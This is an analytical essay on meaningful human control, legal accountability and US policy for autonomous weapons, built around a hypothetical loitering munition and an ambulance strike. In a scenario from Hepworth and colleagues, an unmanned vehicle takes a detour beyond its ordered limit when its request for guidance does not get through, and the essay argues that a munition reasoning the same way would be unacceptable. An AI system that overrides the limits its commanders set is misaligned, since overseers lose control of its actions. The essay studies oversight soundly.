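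In a larger area of 400 square kilometres with two towns in it, the munition behaves exactly as before. It will attack a radar even if the radar is parked beside a clinic, and nobody has checked where the clinics are. Tracking no longer holds, but tracing may well still hold, because a captain who knew all this and launched anyway is easy to hold responsible.

If the area stays small but one munition, or a relay of them, circles for twelve hours, the drone search goes out of date. Families return to their farms in the evening. The radar crew might surrender and leave the transmitter on. A video link that let the captain watch and abort would restore much of the tracking, as long as the enemy doesn't jam it and she doesn't accept the machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias).

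Changing the target from radars to ammunition trucks causes more trouble than either, because the munition now identifies targets by shape and civilians drive similar trucks. Like the husky classifier, the software may rely on the wrong features. Limiting the munition to a small area and a short flight helps only if there are no civilian trucks on the road. Tracing is also at risk, because the manufacturer's engineers may know which trucks the software gets wrong while the captain has seen only a summary of its test scores.

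So one condition can be met without the other. If tracing is met but tracking is not, somebody can be blamed for the family's deaths, but the control did nothing to protect them. A military force that cared only about closing the responsibility gap could settle for that.

### How much can be decided in advance

In the farmland case, nearly all the control came from decisions made before launch. Ekelhof argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that this is true of military force in general, and that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces actually select and approve targets. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she questioned the assumption that operating a crewed weapon is enough to give the operator meaningful control.

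Horowitz and Scharre gave an example that supports Ekelhof. A pilot sent to bomb a fixed, pre-planned target did not choose it, and in the air knows only what the aircraft's sensors and computers show about it. People control such a strike throughout the targeting cycle, so an observer who looked only at the cockpit might wrongly conclude that nobody was in meaningful control of an ordinary air strike. Ekelhof complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and concluded that it was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

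Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, used a similar account to defend autonomous weapons. He argued that a state could lawfully use them in many situations without direct human input at the moment of attack, if it followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapon. The philosopher Peter Asaro wanted a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can exercise control earlier, but disagreed that today's procedures are enough for any future weapon, because a commander can complete every step without understanding the machine.

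Roff and Moyes feared that armies would stretch the word "attack" to fit whatever their weapons could do. If six munitions destroy six radars over twelve hours, the captain may have launched one attack or six, and the law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. Roff and Moyes would require a new order and a new legal judgement for each attack, so the count determines whether the strikes need one of each or six.

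Ekelhof's description of how armed forces work is convincing, and the lists of conditions are weaker because they concentrate on the operator. But an account that spreads control over so many people needs a rule about who must answer for the whole strike.

In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) proposed practical limits that an army could apply without first agreeing on a theory. The first group covers how the force uses the weapon: the types of target, the area, the duration, the scale of the effects, and a means of switching it off. The second covers the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away while it operates. The third is human supervision, with the ability to intervene. These are roughly the settings that mattered for the captain's munition, and an outsider can check most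 of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini noted in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the ICRC called for new binding rules because it was concerned about losing human control.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the wide support for meaningful human control concealed disagreement about what it requires. For example, if the captain's munition flies for twelve hours over empty farmland without a radio link, it could meet Roorda's standard, but it fails the robot arms control committee's test because nobody can abort it. There is also a deeper split, which Horowitz and Scharre described, between people who see meaningful human control as a way of complying with existing law and those who see it as an extra rule. On the second view, a weapon that complied with every existing rule could still be illegal.

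Article 36 did not really deny that the phrase was vague. Article 36 (2016) said in a briefing for diplomats that it had always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate, and Roff and Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to work out a definition. This defence was reasonable at the time, but it is less persuasive now that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition and no place for the concept in humanitarian law.

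### Command instead of control

Liu and Xu's own version, written for AI in general, combines human understanding, the ability to intervene, and traceable responsibility. They would let software handle routine tasks alone, but in high-risk tasks, including the use of autonomous weapons, it could only support human decisions. Taken literally, that rule would forbid even the 20-minute radar mission.

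In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing control with command. They noted that the government experts meeting in Geneva had themselves moved on to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their model is mission command, the doctrine under which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. They took the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who had suggested writing instructions for an autonomous system in advance, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues gave the machine more freedom than Devitt had to interpret what its commander intended.

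Their two practical arguments concerned jamming and speed, the same pressures that Sparrow had expected to end human approval of each strike. A standard that depends on constant contact fails under jamming, when it is most needed, and an operator who has to direct every action loses the speed that made the machine worth having.

But they defined control as "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions", which is narrower than what most earlier writers meant. Roff wrote in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that even the earliest version of the idea did not require physical control of the weapon. She understood control as the structures and rules that people create to manage the conduct of war. Much of meaningful human command would fit easily within that definition, or Roorda's.

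The machine's freedom to interpret orders is new, and an example from Hepworth and colleagues shows the problem with it. A commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly covered route, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, and the vehicle's message asking for guidance does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall intent was to save the soldier's life. The commander receives notice of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

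That behaviour is sensible in an ambulance. But a munition that reasoned the same way might search slightly outside its permitted area because it had been ordered to destroy radars, and no commander could usefully approve the result afterwards. Limits matter more when a machine is meant to kill, and it has to treat them as fixed.

Mission command also relies on trust between people, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot share in it. A human lieutenant who exceeds orders can be questioned and punished. For machines, Hepworth and colleagues hold the whole military unit accountable, which leaves open who in the unit would have to explain a bad strike.

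### Soldiers on the last decision

Soldiers disagree about whether a person should have to approve each attack. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's law school, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Cook tried to define meaningful human control in a way that military lawyers could use. Other military writers have focused on the moment of firing.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for keeping a person in control of the decision to fire. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible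 for it.

Ramos argues that close combat on the ground depends on judging what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Software compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and he thinks more data and computing power will not turn that into judgement. He would welcome AI that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors.

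His story is awkward evidence for his conclusion, because a trained officer with plenty of information and full authority still made the wrong decision. It is better evidence about accountability, because everybody knew within minutes whose decision it had been, and he said so himself.

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* accepts that requiring a person to authorise every attack would count as meaningful human control, but objects that this "negates the added advantage of autonomous capabilities", since human decisions can be slower and prone to mistakes. It treats a clear line of responsibility as important but irrelevant to how well the system performs. If human approval makes strikes less accurate, insisting on it could lead to more civilian deaths, and Ramos's example does not rule this out. Testing is needed to find out whether approval does reduce accuracy,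 and the results may differ between radars at sea and people in a street.

### What a record would have to show

The ICRC and SIPRI limits are the easiest to check after a strike. An investigator would need records of the area, time and target profile that the captain entered, the munition's flight path, the moment of impact, and any attempt to abort. Strike footage could also show what was near the radar.

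For Article 36 and for Horowitz and Scharre, the record has to establish what the captain knew and whether she made a real decision. Even a decision log may not show whether she approved an attack in four seconds by reflex or because she had the experience to recognise a familiar target, so somebody would have to question her. Roff and Moyes would need the same evidence for each attack, along with the weapon's test and maintenance history and proof that people faced consequences when things went wrong.

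Film of a single strike cannot establish tracking, because tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Film of a strike on a radar alone in a field cannot show whether the system would have held fire if children had been beside it. Establishing that requires test results and records of many other missions, including those in which the munition found something and did not attack. Tracing requires documents that no camera produces: the captain's training file, the warnings the manufacturer passed on, and the order that assigned her the mission.

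On Ekelhof's account, investigators would need the approvals, damage estimates and legal advice from every phase of the targeting cycle. Under Hepworth and colleagues' approach, they would need the exact wording of the commander's order, the machine's interpretation of it, and a record of each departure from the order, including messages that never arrived.

Even a complete file might give a misleading picture of how much control people had. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warned that armed forces and emergency services may turn a principle such as meaningful human control into logs, prompts and formal sign-offs that "merely demonstrate control on paper". Operators would remain formally responsible but lose any practical chance to stop and object.

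Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, tried to include the record in a numerical score. They rate a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state that deploys it understands it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is

0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when the most civilian-looking target has an 85% chance of being civilian. None of the eleven state cyber operations that were scored came close to passing. The weights are illustrative, and the pass mark assumes that the military advantage must be at least fifteen times the harm, a ratio no court has adopted.

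The log carries little weight in the total score. A weapon with full marks on everything else but no surviving log would score 0.90 and pass. A weapon with a perfect log would score 0.85 and fail if its abort command depended on a link that might be unavailable, because it would get only half marks for override. Nayak and colleagues therefore also check each rating separately, and the weapon without a log would fail that check. They give full marks for audit only if a body outside the unit that used the weapon can review the log.

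## Who can be held liable in law

Even with a complete log, an investigator has to match what it shows to a legal rule. Suppose a captain, with her colonel's approval, launches an autonomous munition to find and attack armoured vehicles along a road. The munition misidentifies an ambulance as one and destroys it, killing the driver and a patient. The captain, the colonel and the contractor that built the software all had good reason to think the weapon would attack only military vehicles. Nobody has committed a war crime, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind, which none of them had and a munition cannot have. The state may still owe compensation. How different the facts would have to be for someone to be liable depends on which law applies and what that person did.

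### What the captain knew

Two treaties define the crimes that matter most here: Additional Protocol I (1977), which extended the Geneva Conventions, and the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), which created the court (ICC) in The Hague. The United States has ratified neither, so American officers mostly answer to American military law.

In a report on human responsibility for autonomous weapons, SIPRI (2022) showed that Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute define an unlawful attack differently. Under the Protocol, the attack must kill or seriously injure civilians, and the attacker must have acted "wilfully". Under the Rome Statute, directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if it hurts nobody, but the attacker must have done it "intentionally".

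Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general mental requirement of "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. Heller points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this protects even a grossly careless soldier who attacks an ambulance honestly believing it is a tank.

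The captain is plainly guilty if she sends the munition to kill civilians, or if she is virtually certain that it will. The dispute is about a captain who knows that the munition sometimes confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles and launches it anyway. British and American lawyers call this recklessness if the risk was unjustifiable. Many European legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, which usually requires that she foresaw the harm and reconciled herself to it. If she never thought about the risk but should have, she was only negligent.

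The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view. Most scholars think that article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness. The International Criminal Court's early decisions on *dolus eventualis* were inconsistent. According to *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009), pre-trial judges accepted it in the Lubanga case in 2007 but declined to rely on it in the Katanga case a year later. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Zamani, 2025) treats Katanga as having excluded it. That seems too strong a reading, but the Appeals Chamber did later require virtual certainty, in its 2014 Lubanga judgment. Some lawyers still argue that "intentionally" in the crimes of unlawful attack sets its own, possibly lower, standard.

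Lowering the standard might not help much. The Asser Institute's *New publication* summarises a 2021 article by the lawyer Marta Bo, who found that even *dolus eventualis* would often be missing when people work with partly autonomous systems, because the machine changes what they understand about the risk. A captain who has not grasped a danger can hardly have accepted it. Zamani reports Jonathan Kwik's proposal to give commanders rigorous technical training, so that they no longer act on a vague sense that something could go wrong. Such training would also make it harder for the captain to plead ignorance afterwards.

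Negligence is not enough for these crimes under either treaty. Some countries prosecute certain negligent war crimes, and others treat carelessness as a disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary offences that cover negligent killing could apply to some wartime conduct, although soldiers have immunity for acts of war that comply with humanitarian law. A careless captain is therefore more likely to face her own army's disciplinary system than an international court. Under article 33, the colonel's order to launch excuses her only if she had a legal duty to obey it, she did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

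A captain who does nothing wrong at launch might still see a red cross on the video feed and fail to press the abort button. Governments negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule for omissions, so the statute has none. The Protocol, however, requires states to repress serious breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that a person seems able to commit a crime by omission only where the law defines the crime by its result. The Protocol's definition, which requires death or injury, fits this condition better than the statute's. A recording of the captain watching her screen could therefore support a conviction under the Protocol but be insufficient under the statute.

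### The colonel and the missing subordinate

A colonel who orders an attack that he knows will kill civilians is liable for ordering a crime. Command responsibility is a separate ground of liability for superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Zamani traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, although he said American attacks had cut him off from them.

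The Protocol put the idea into a treaty. Under article 86, superiors are liable if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing a breach or was about to, and they did not do everything feasible to stop it. Article 87 tells states to make commanders prevent and report breaches and discipline those responsible. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable on these conditions:

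- Forces under their effective command and control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

Command responsibility is an attractive doctrine for autonomous weapons because its "should have known" standard lets courts convict a commander who was merely negligent. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whose work SIPRI discusses, argue that commanders can have effective control over a weapon itself if they can monitor it, change its instructions and abort its mission. They would also expect a commander to install an available software update that made the weapon more accurate.

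Most lawyers reject the comparison between a weapon and a subordinate. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), argued that the doctrine of command responsibility depends on a relationship between individuals, and that control over a weapon is different. The colonel also had no crime to prevent or punish, because the munition has no intent and the captain made an honest mistake. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests that commanders could be liable under the doctrine for deploying a weapon with foreseeable defects, but this leaves out the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime. A prosecutor could charge the colonel with committing the crime himself, but would then have to prove intent and could no longer rely on the "should have known" standard.

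The doctrine of command responsibility works normally when a person commits a crime with the weapon. In the case of Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not name the guilty subordinates if they can show that they belonged to a group under the superior's control. This helps when it is unclear which of several operators entered an unlawful target, but not if none of them had a guilty mind.

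### What Bemba's acquittal changed

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement that sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002. The ICC's trial judges convicted him in 2016 of murder, rape and pillage by those troops and sentenced him to 18 years. In 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains that many of the acts fell outside the charges, leaving one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority also found seven errors in the trial judges' conclusion that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures. Among other errors, the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country, and had blamed him because inquiries he ordered achieved little.

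According to the ICC's full judgment, commanders may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of different measures, including their effect on military operations. They may choose the least disruptive measure if they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify what the commander should have done in practice.

The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted Bemba's excuses uncritically, since he had not pointed to any investigation that he had attempted and found impossible. An expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complained that the majority had set the bar "quite low". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* supported critics who feared that remote commanders could use distance to shirk their duties.

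Suppose the colonel learns that one of his captains has been deliberately using the munition against ambulances. Under the Bemba judgment, he might not have to ground the whole fleet if removing and reporting her would be enough. A prosecutor would have to specify the measure he should have taken, and a decision log would make this easier by showing which options were available and when. The colonel would also find it hard to argue that he was too far away to act if he had live video at headquarters and could disable the munitions from his desk. Bemba, by contrast, had difficulty conducting inquiries on another country's territory.

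### The people who wrote the software

Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime, including by providing the means to commit it. They can be far from the battlefield, but they must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who tries to make a reliable vehicle detector but does it badly has no such purpose. War crimes law also requires a connection with an armed conflict, which is harder to show if the engineer wrote the software in peacetime and easier to show if the contractor updates the weapon during the war.

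Heller thought that having so many people involved could make it easier to find somebody guilty. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But there must be a crime to aid, and the officer did not commit one. A prosecutor could instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, which the statute allows, but knowing about a flaw is very different from intending to kill policemen. Zamani describes a proposal by Paola Gaeta to treat the weapon itself as the unwitting intermediary. Courts would have to stretch the statute to do that, since it refers to committing a crime through another "person".

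Company executives can be liable as superiors only if an employee is guilty of a crime. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors than for military commanders, because civilians must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

### The state

Under article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The general law of state responsibility also makes the state responsible for soldiers' conduct, because it treats them as organs of the state even when they exceed their orders. A state is responsible for a private contractor's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

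The Lieber Institute worries that it will be hard to attribute an attack to the state if the weapon acted unpredictably and without specific human direction. Kuwali argues in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that the state is responsible for what its forces do, even when machines carry it out. Kuwali's argument is stronger, at least in the ambulance case, because the captain who launched the munition is a member of the armed forces.

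It is harder to show that the state broke a rule, because lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as a violation. The family might have a stronger case if it can point to a failure before the strike. States that have joined the Protocol must review new weapons for legality, provide legal advisers and train their forces. According to SIPRI, however, there are few agreed standards for these weapon reviews, and states do not have to publish the results.

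Even a good claim may fail. International claims usually need a government to bring them, and a government that wants to avoid a dispute can choose not to. If the family sues in a foreign court, the state being sued can generally claim immunity. The Lieber Institute adds that evidence about the system's design and training data may be classified.

### Changing one fact about the ambulance

Suppose first that the captain and the colonel had seen tests in which 2% of the vehicles the munition attacked were civilian. The captain still expected her own launch to hit a military vehicle, so she did not have the knowledge that article 30 requires. But if the colonel approved 200 launches, and each led to one attack, the chance of at least one wrongful strike was

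1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The officer was almost certain that the munitions would eventually hit a civilian vehicle. This strengthens a case for recklessness under the Protocol, especially if he could easily have kept the munitions off roads that ambulances used. It probably does not make him guilty of directing an attack at civilians, since every artillery commander also expects a few shells to go astray. The state would have to explain why it fielded the weapon, though no treaty sets a maximum error rate. The evidence would be the test report, proof that each officer received it, and a count of all the launches.

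The captain faces more legal risk if she ignores a warning. If a hospital radios before launch that an ambulance is on the road and she believes the message, she may know that the munition will hit it. Launching anyway could be a crime under both treaties. If the message arrives after launch, the prosecutor has to deal with the disagreement about omissions. The log would need to show when the warning reached her screen, whether she opened it, and whether the abort command still worked. Video from the munition could show that the red cross was visible to its camera, but not that the captain saw the picture. If she committed a crime and the colonel learned of it but did nothing, he could be liable for failing to punish her.

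Suppose a commander's orders allow her to launch an autonomous weapon only within an hour of a surveillance flight, and she launches it six hours after the last one. She has probably breached the duty to take precautions, which could make the state responsible. SIPRI notes that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a court may treat it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians. If she overlooked the time, she was negligent and might face discipline. If she saw that the surveillance was out of date and launched because she did not care who might be hit, the case for recklessness is much stronger. Timestamps can prove how old the information was, but showing that she noticed would take messages or testimony.

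Suppose the contractor changed how the munition recognises vans, and the army installed the new version without reviewing or testing it. Users are entitled to assume that others have done their jobs, so the captain is probably not liable unless she knew that the update had not been reviewed. The state may have broken its duty to review the weapon. SIPRI found some agreement that a change affecting how a weapon complies with the law requires a new review, but not on how to identify such a change. An engineer who hid a dangerous test result might face a domestic prosecution or a lawsuit, even if a war crimes charge failed. Strike footage would be almost no help to investigators, who would need the version history, the test results and the name of whoever approved the installation.

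If an autonomous weapon hits a second ambulance a week after the first, the officers' excuses are weaker. Heller wrote of the "predictable unpredictability" of these weapons, and thought an operator could hardly plead ignorance after seeing one misbehave. Article 30 of the Rome Statute may still not cover the officers, because knowing that it happened once is not the same as being certain that it will happen again. But anyone who read the report on the first strike and changed nothing now looks reckless.

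### Whether the gap matters

Some harm would go unpunished under all of these rules, as Sparrow feared. Heller argued that this is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if more harm would go unpunished with them than with soldiers. Soldiers also kill people by mistake without committing a crime, for example when wind blows bombs into a residential area or more civilians arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is in the air. Heller found only one narrow accountability gap specific to autonomous weapons, which arises when investigators cannot identify the guilty person and that person's group is outside every chain of command.

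Heller said that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to cognitive biases. He thought machines would probably comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers in time, because technology is far more likely to improve than human decision-making, but he did not say that they already did.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo rejected the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Armed forces mostly combine people with machines, so an error may begin with the workers who labelled the training images, pass through the software and end with an officer who trusted the result. It makes little sense to attribute such an error to only the people or only the machine. Bo also noted that reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking,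 and that a machine's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield.

Bo also denied that the gap is inevitable. It exists partly because the law concentrates on intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to deal with unintended harm. Calling a strike a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. She expected criminal law to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that people should have foreseen, but warned against simply blaming the nearest person. In some aviation accidents, investigators still held pilots responsible after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

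Heller is right that unpunished mistakes are nothing new, but his test, whether machines make more of them than soldiers do, ignores how likely a victim's family is to see anyone convicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 100 wrongful strikes and somebody is criminally liable for 40 of them. Machines that replace the soldiers carry out 50 wrongful strikes, and somebody is liable for five. The number of strikes for which nobody is liable falls from 60 to 45, so the machines pass Heller's test. Yet the family's chance of seeing a conviction falls from 40% to 10%. Halving the number of wrongful strikes is a strong reason to prefer the machines, but it does not make the officers who use them more accountable.

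Without the statistics that Bo says are missing, critics cannot show that machines widen the gap either. Her argument that the law could change is more persuasive. But if courts punish people for ignoring foreseeable risks, as she prefers, the captain is the easiest defendant and could become the scapegoat that Bo wants to avoid.

### Making the state pay without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof argues for relying less on criminal law. In 2016 she proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by autonomous weapons, even if no one proved that an individual was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks, arguing that the law of war has "a built-in accountability gap". Prosecutors could still charge individuals with war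 crimes.

If states were liable without proof of fault, the ambulance driver's family would find it much easier to bring a claim. They would have to show that the munition killed him and which state launched it, but not what the captain believed or whether the software update needed a review. A bystander's film and a fragment with a serial number might be enough. The state would have less reason to hide evidence of what its officers were thinking, but just as much reason to deny that the munition was its own.

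War torts remain a proposal, and states would have to give up some of their immunity for them to work. A rich state might treat compensation as a running cost of the war and keep fighting the same way. The captain and the colonel would pay nothing, so any pressure on them would have to come from superiors who were tired of paying for their strikes.

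## What written rules require of humans and of records

A superior who wants to know why a strike went wrong depends on the records the force kept. Military policy largely determines what those records are and how closely a person must be involved in the strike. The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets.

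### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known rule requires engineers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

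This rule does not require anyone to approve or even watch each strike. Suppose a captain sends a loitering munition to look for enemy radars. The munition must finish its attack within the area and time she intended, or break off or prompt her for further input. Its controls must show her its status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. Her service must certify that she has had the right training, and she must use the weapon with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Under these conditions, the munition may choose a radar by itself.

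Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on meaningful human control, was running the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office when the 2023 version came out. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive also allows for some wrongful strikes. It requires the armed forces to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It doesn't give a number for acceptable levels, and a senior official oversees the choice of thresholds. Simpson and Müller wanted governments to regulate this "tolerance level", but here the army's own department sets it.

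### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are in both groups. Among other things, the officials check the legal review, the testing and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon needs a new approval if engineers later change its algorithms or intended targets so much that the original no longer covers it.

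Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

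The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on how an operator describes the target. A munition needs no senior review if it can attack only a particular formation of tanks that an operator has selected, but it does need one if it looks for any tank of a given model, because a type of target is not a "specific target group" under the directive. Anduril's Altius drone is a harder case because it is semi-autonomous only by choice. Whether it needs a review depends on whether the armed forces "intend" to use its autonomous mode.

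It is even less clear whether the directive covers decision-support software. The directive covers weapon systems that suggest and rank targets, but excludes any system that is not a weapon system. A program that sends recommendations to a headquarters, where staff then assign an aircraft, could fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would close a large gap in the directive, because such software already does much of the target selection.

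In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The requirement also applies under any successor to the directive, though if a new version dropped the review, there would be no waivers to report.

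### What the directive makes the Pentagon record

The directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review. The Pentagon's testing office must set standards for collecting data after the armed forces field a weapon, and someone must monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, inputs and use that could make it fail. The technology and its data sources must be "auditable by" relevant personnel.

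All this helps an engineer check whether the weapon still works, but it is much less useful to an investigator who wants to know why a captain approved a particular strike. The directive does not require anyone to log each strike, keep the log for a minimum period or show it to anybody outside the department, so an army could comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct the captain's decision a month later.

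### The update that the White House ordered

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum does not specify which definitions or approvals should change. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

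"Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A munition without a radio link would fail this test in flight, though the Pentagon could argue that correcting the software before the next launch is enough.

The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders accountable for meeting obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. The section does not cover a foreign family killed by mistake, and the memorandum does not require a record of each strike. It does order a separate policy on AI in national security systems that must include reporting requirements, which its drafters could extend to strikes. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations article,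 that accountability rests with the military chain of command rather than external regulators.

The Pentagon's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August, three weeks before the deadline. (DoW stands for "Department of War", the administration's second name for the Pentagon.) It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update afterwards, so the 2023 version is the last confirmed one.

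### The Senate's record-keeping provision

Because the directive is only a policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the directive's main rules into law by adding provisions to the annual defence bill. These would make the existing review process a legal requirement, require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and require systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

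The language on records closely resembles a clause in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced a few days earlier. His bill also covers "human operator actions", and the records must be good enough for a later review of whether the people involved complied with the bill. Such records would be much closer to a decision log than anything in the directive. The bill applies to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it would cover decision-support software.

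The bill has generous exceptions, though. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the maker of a cheap one-way drone could say that a recorder was impractical. Operators need to be able to supervise or stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design", which could excuse a manufacturer for designing a weapon that nobody can supervise. The bill does not specify how long the military must keep the records or give anyone outside the military a right to read them.

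Most of the committee's text came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As introduced, their bill tries to define the levels of human judgment. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to life if they failed, and level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate or high risk. These levels measure danger, and the bill does not explain how much judgment either one requires, so the earlier vagueness remains.

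Their bill also has an exemption for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defense secretary must first find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and then notify the defense committees. If no committee objects within 30 days, the weapon is exempt from most of the requirements. Legislators could therefore block an unsupervised weapon before anyone uses it.

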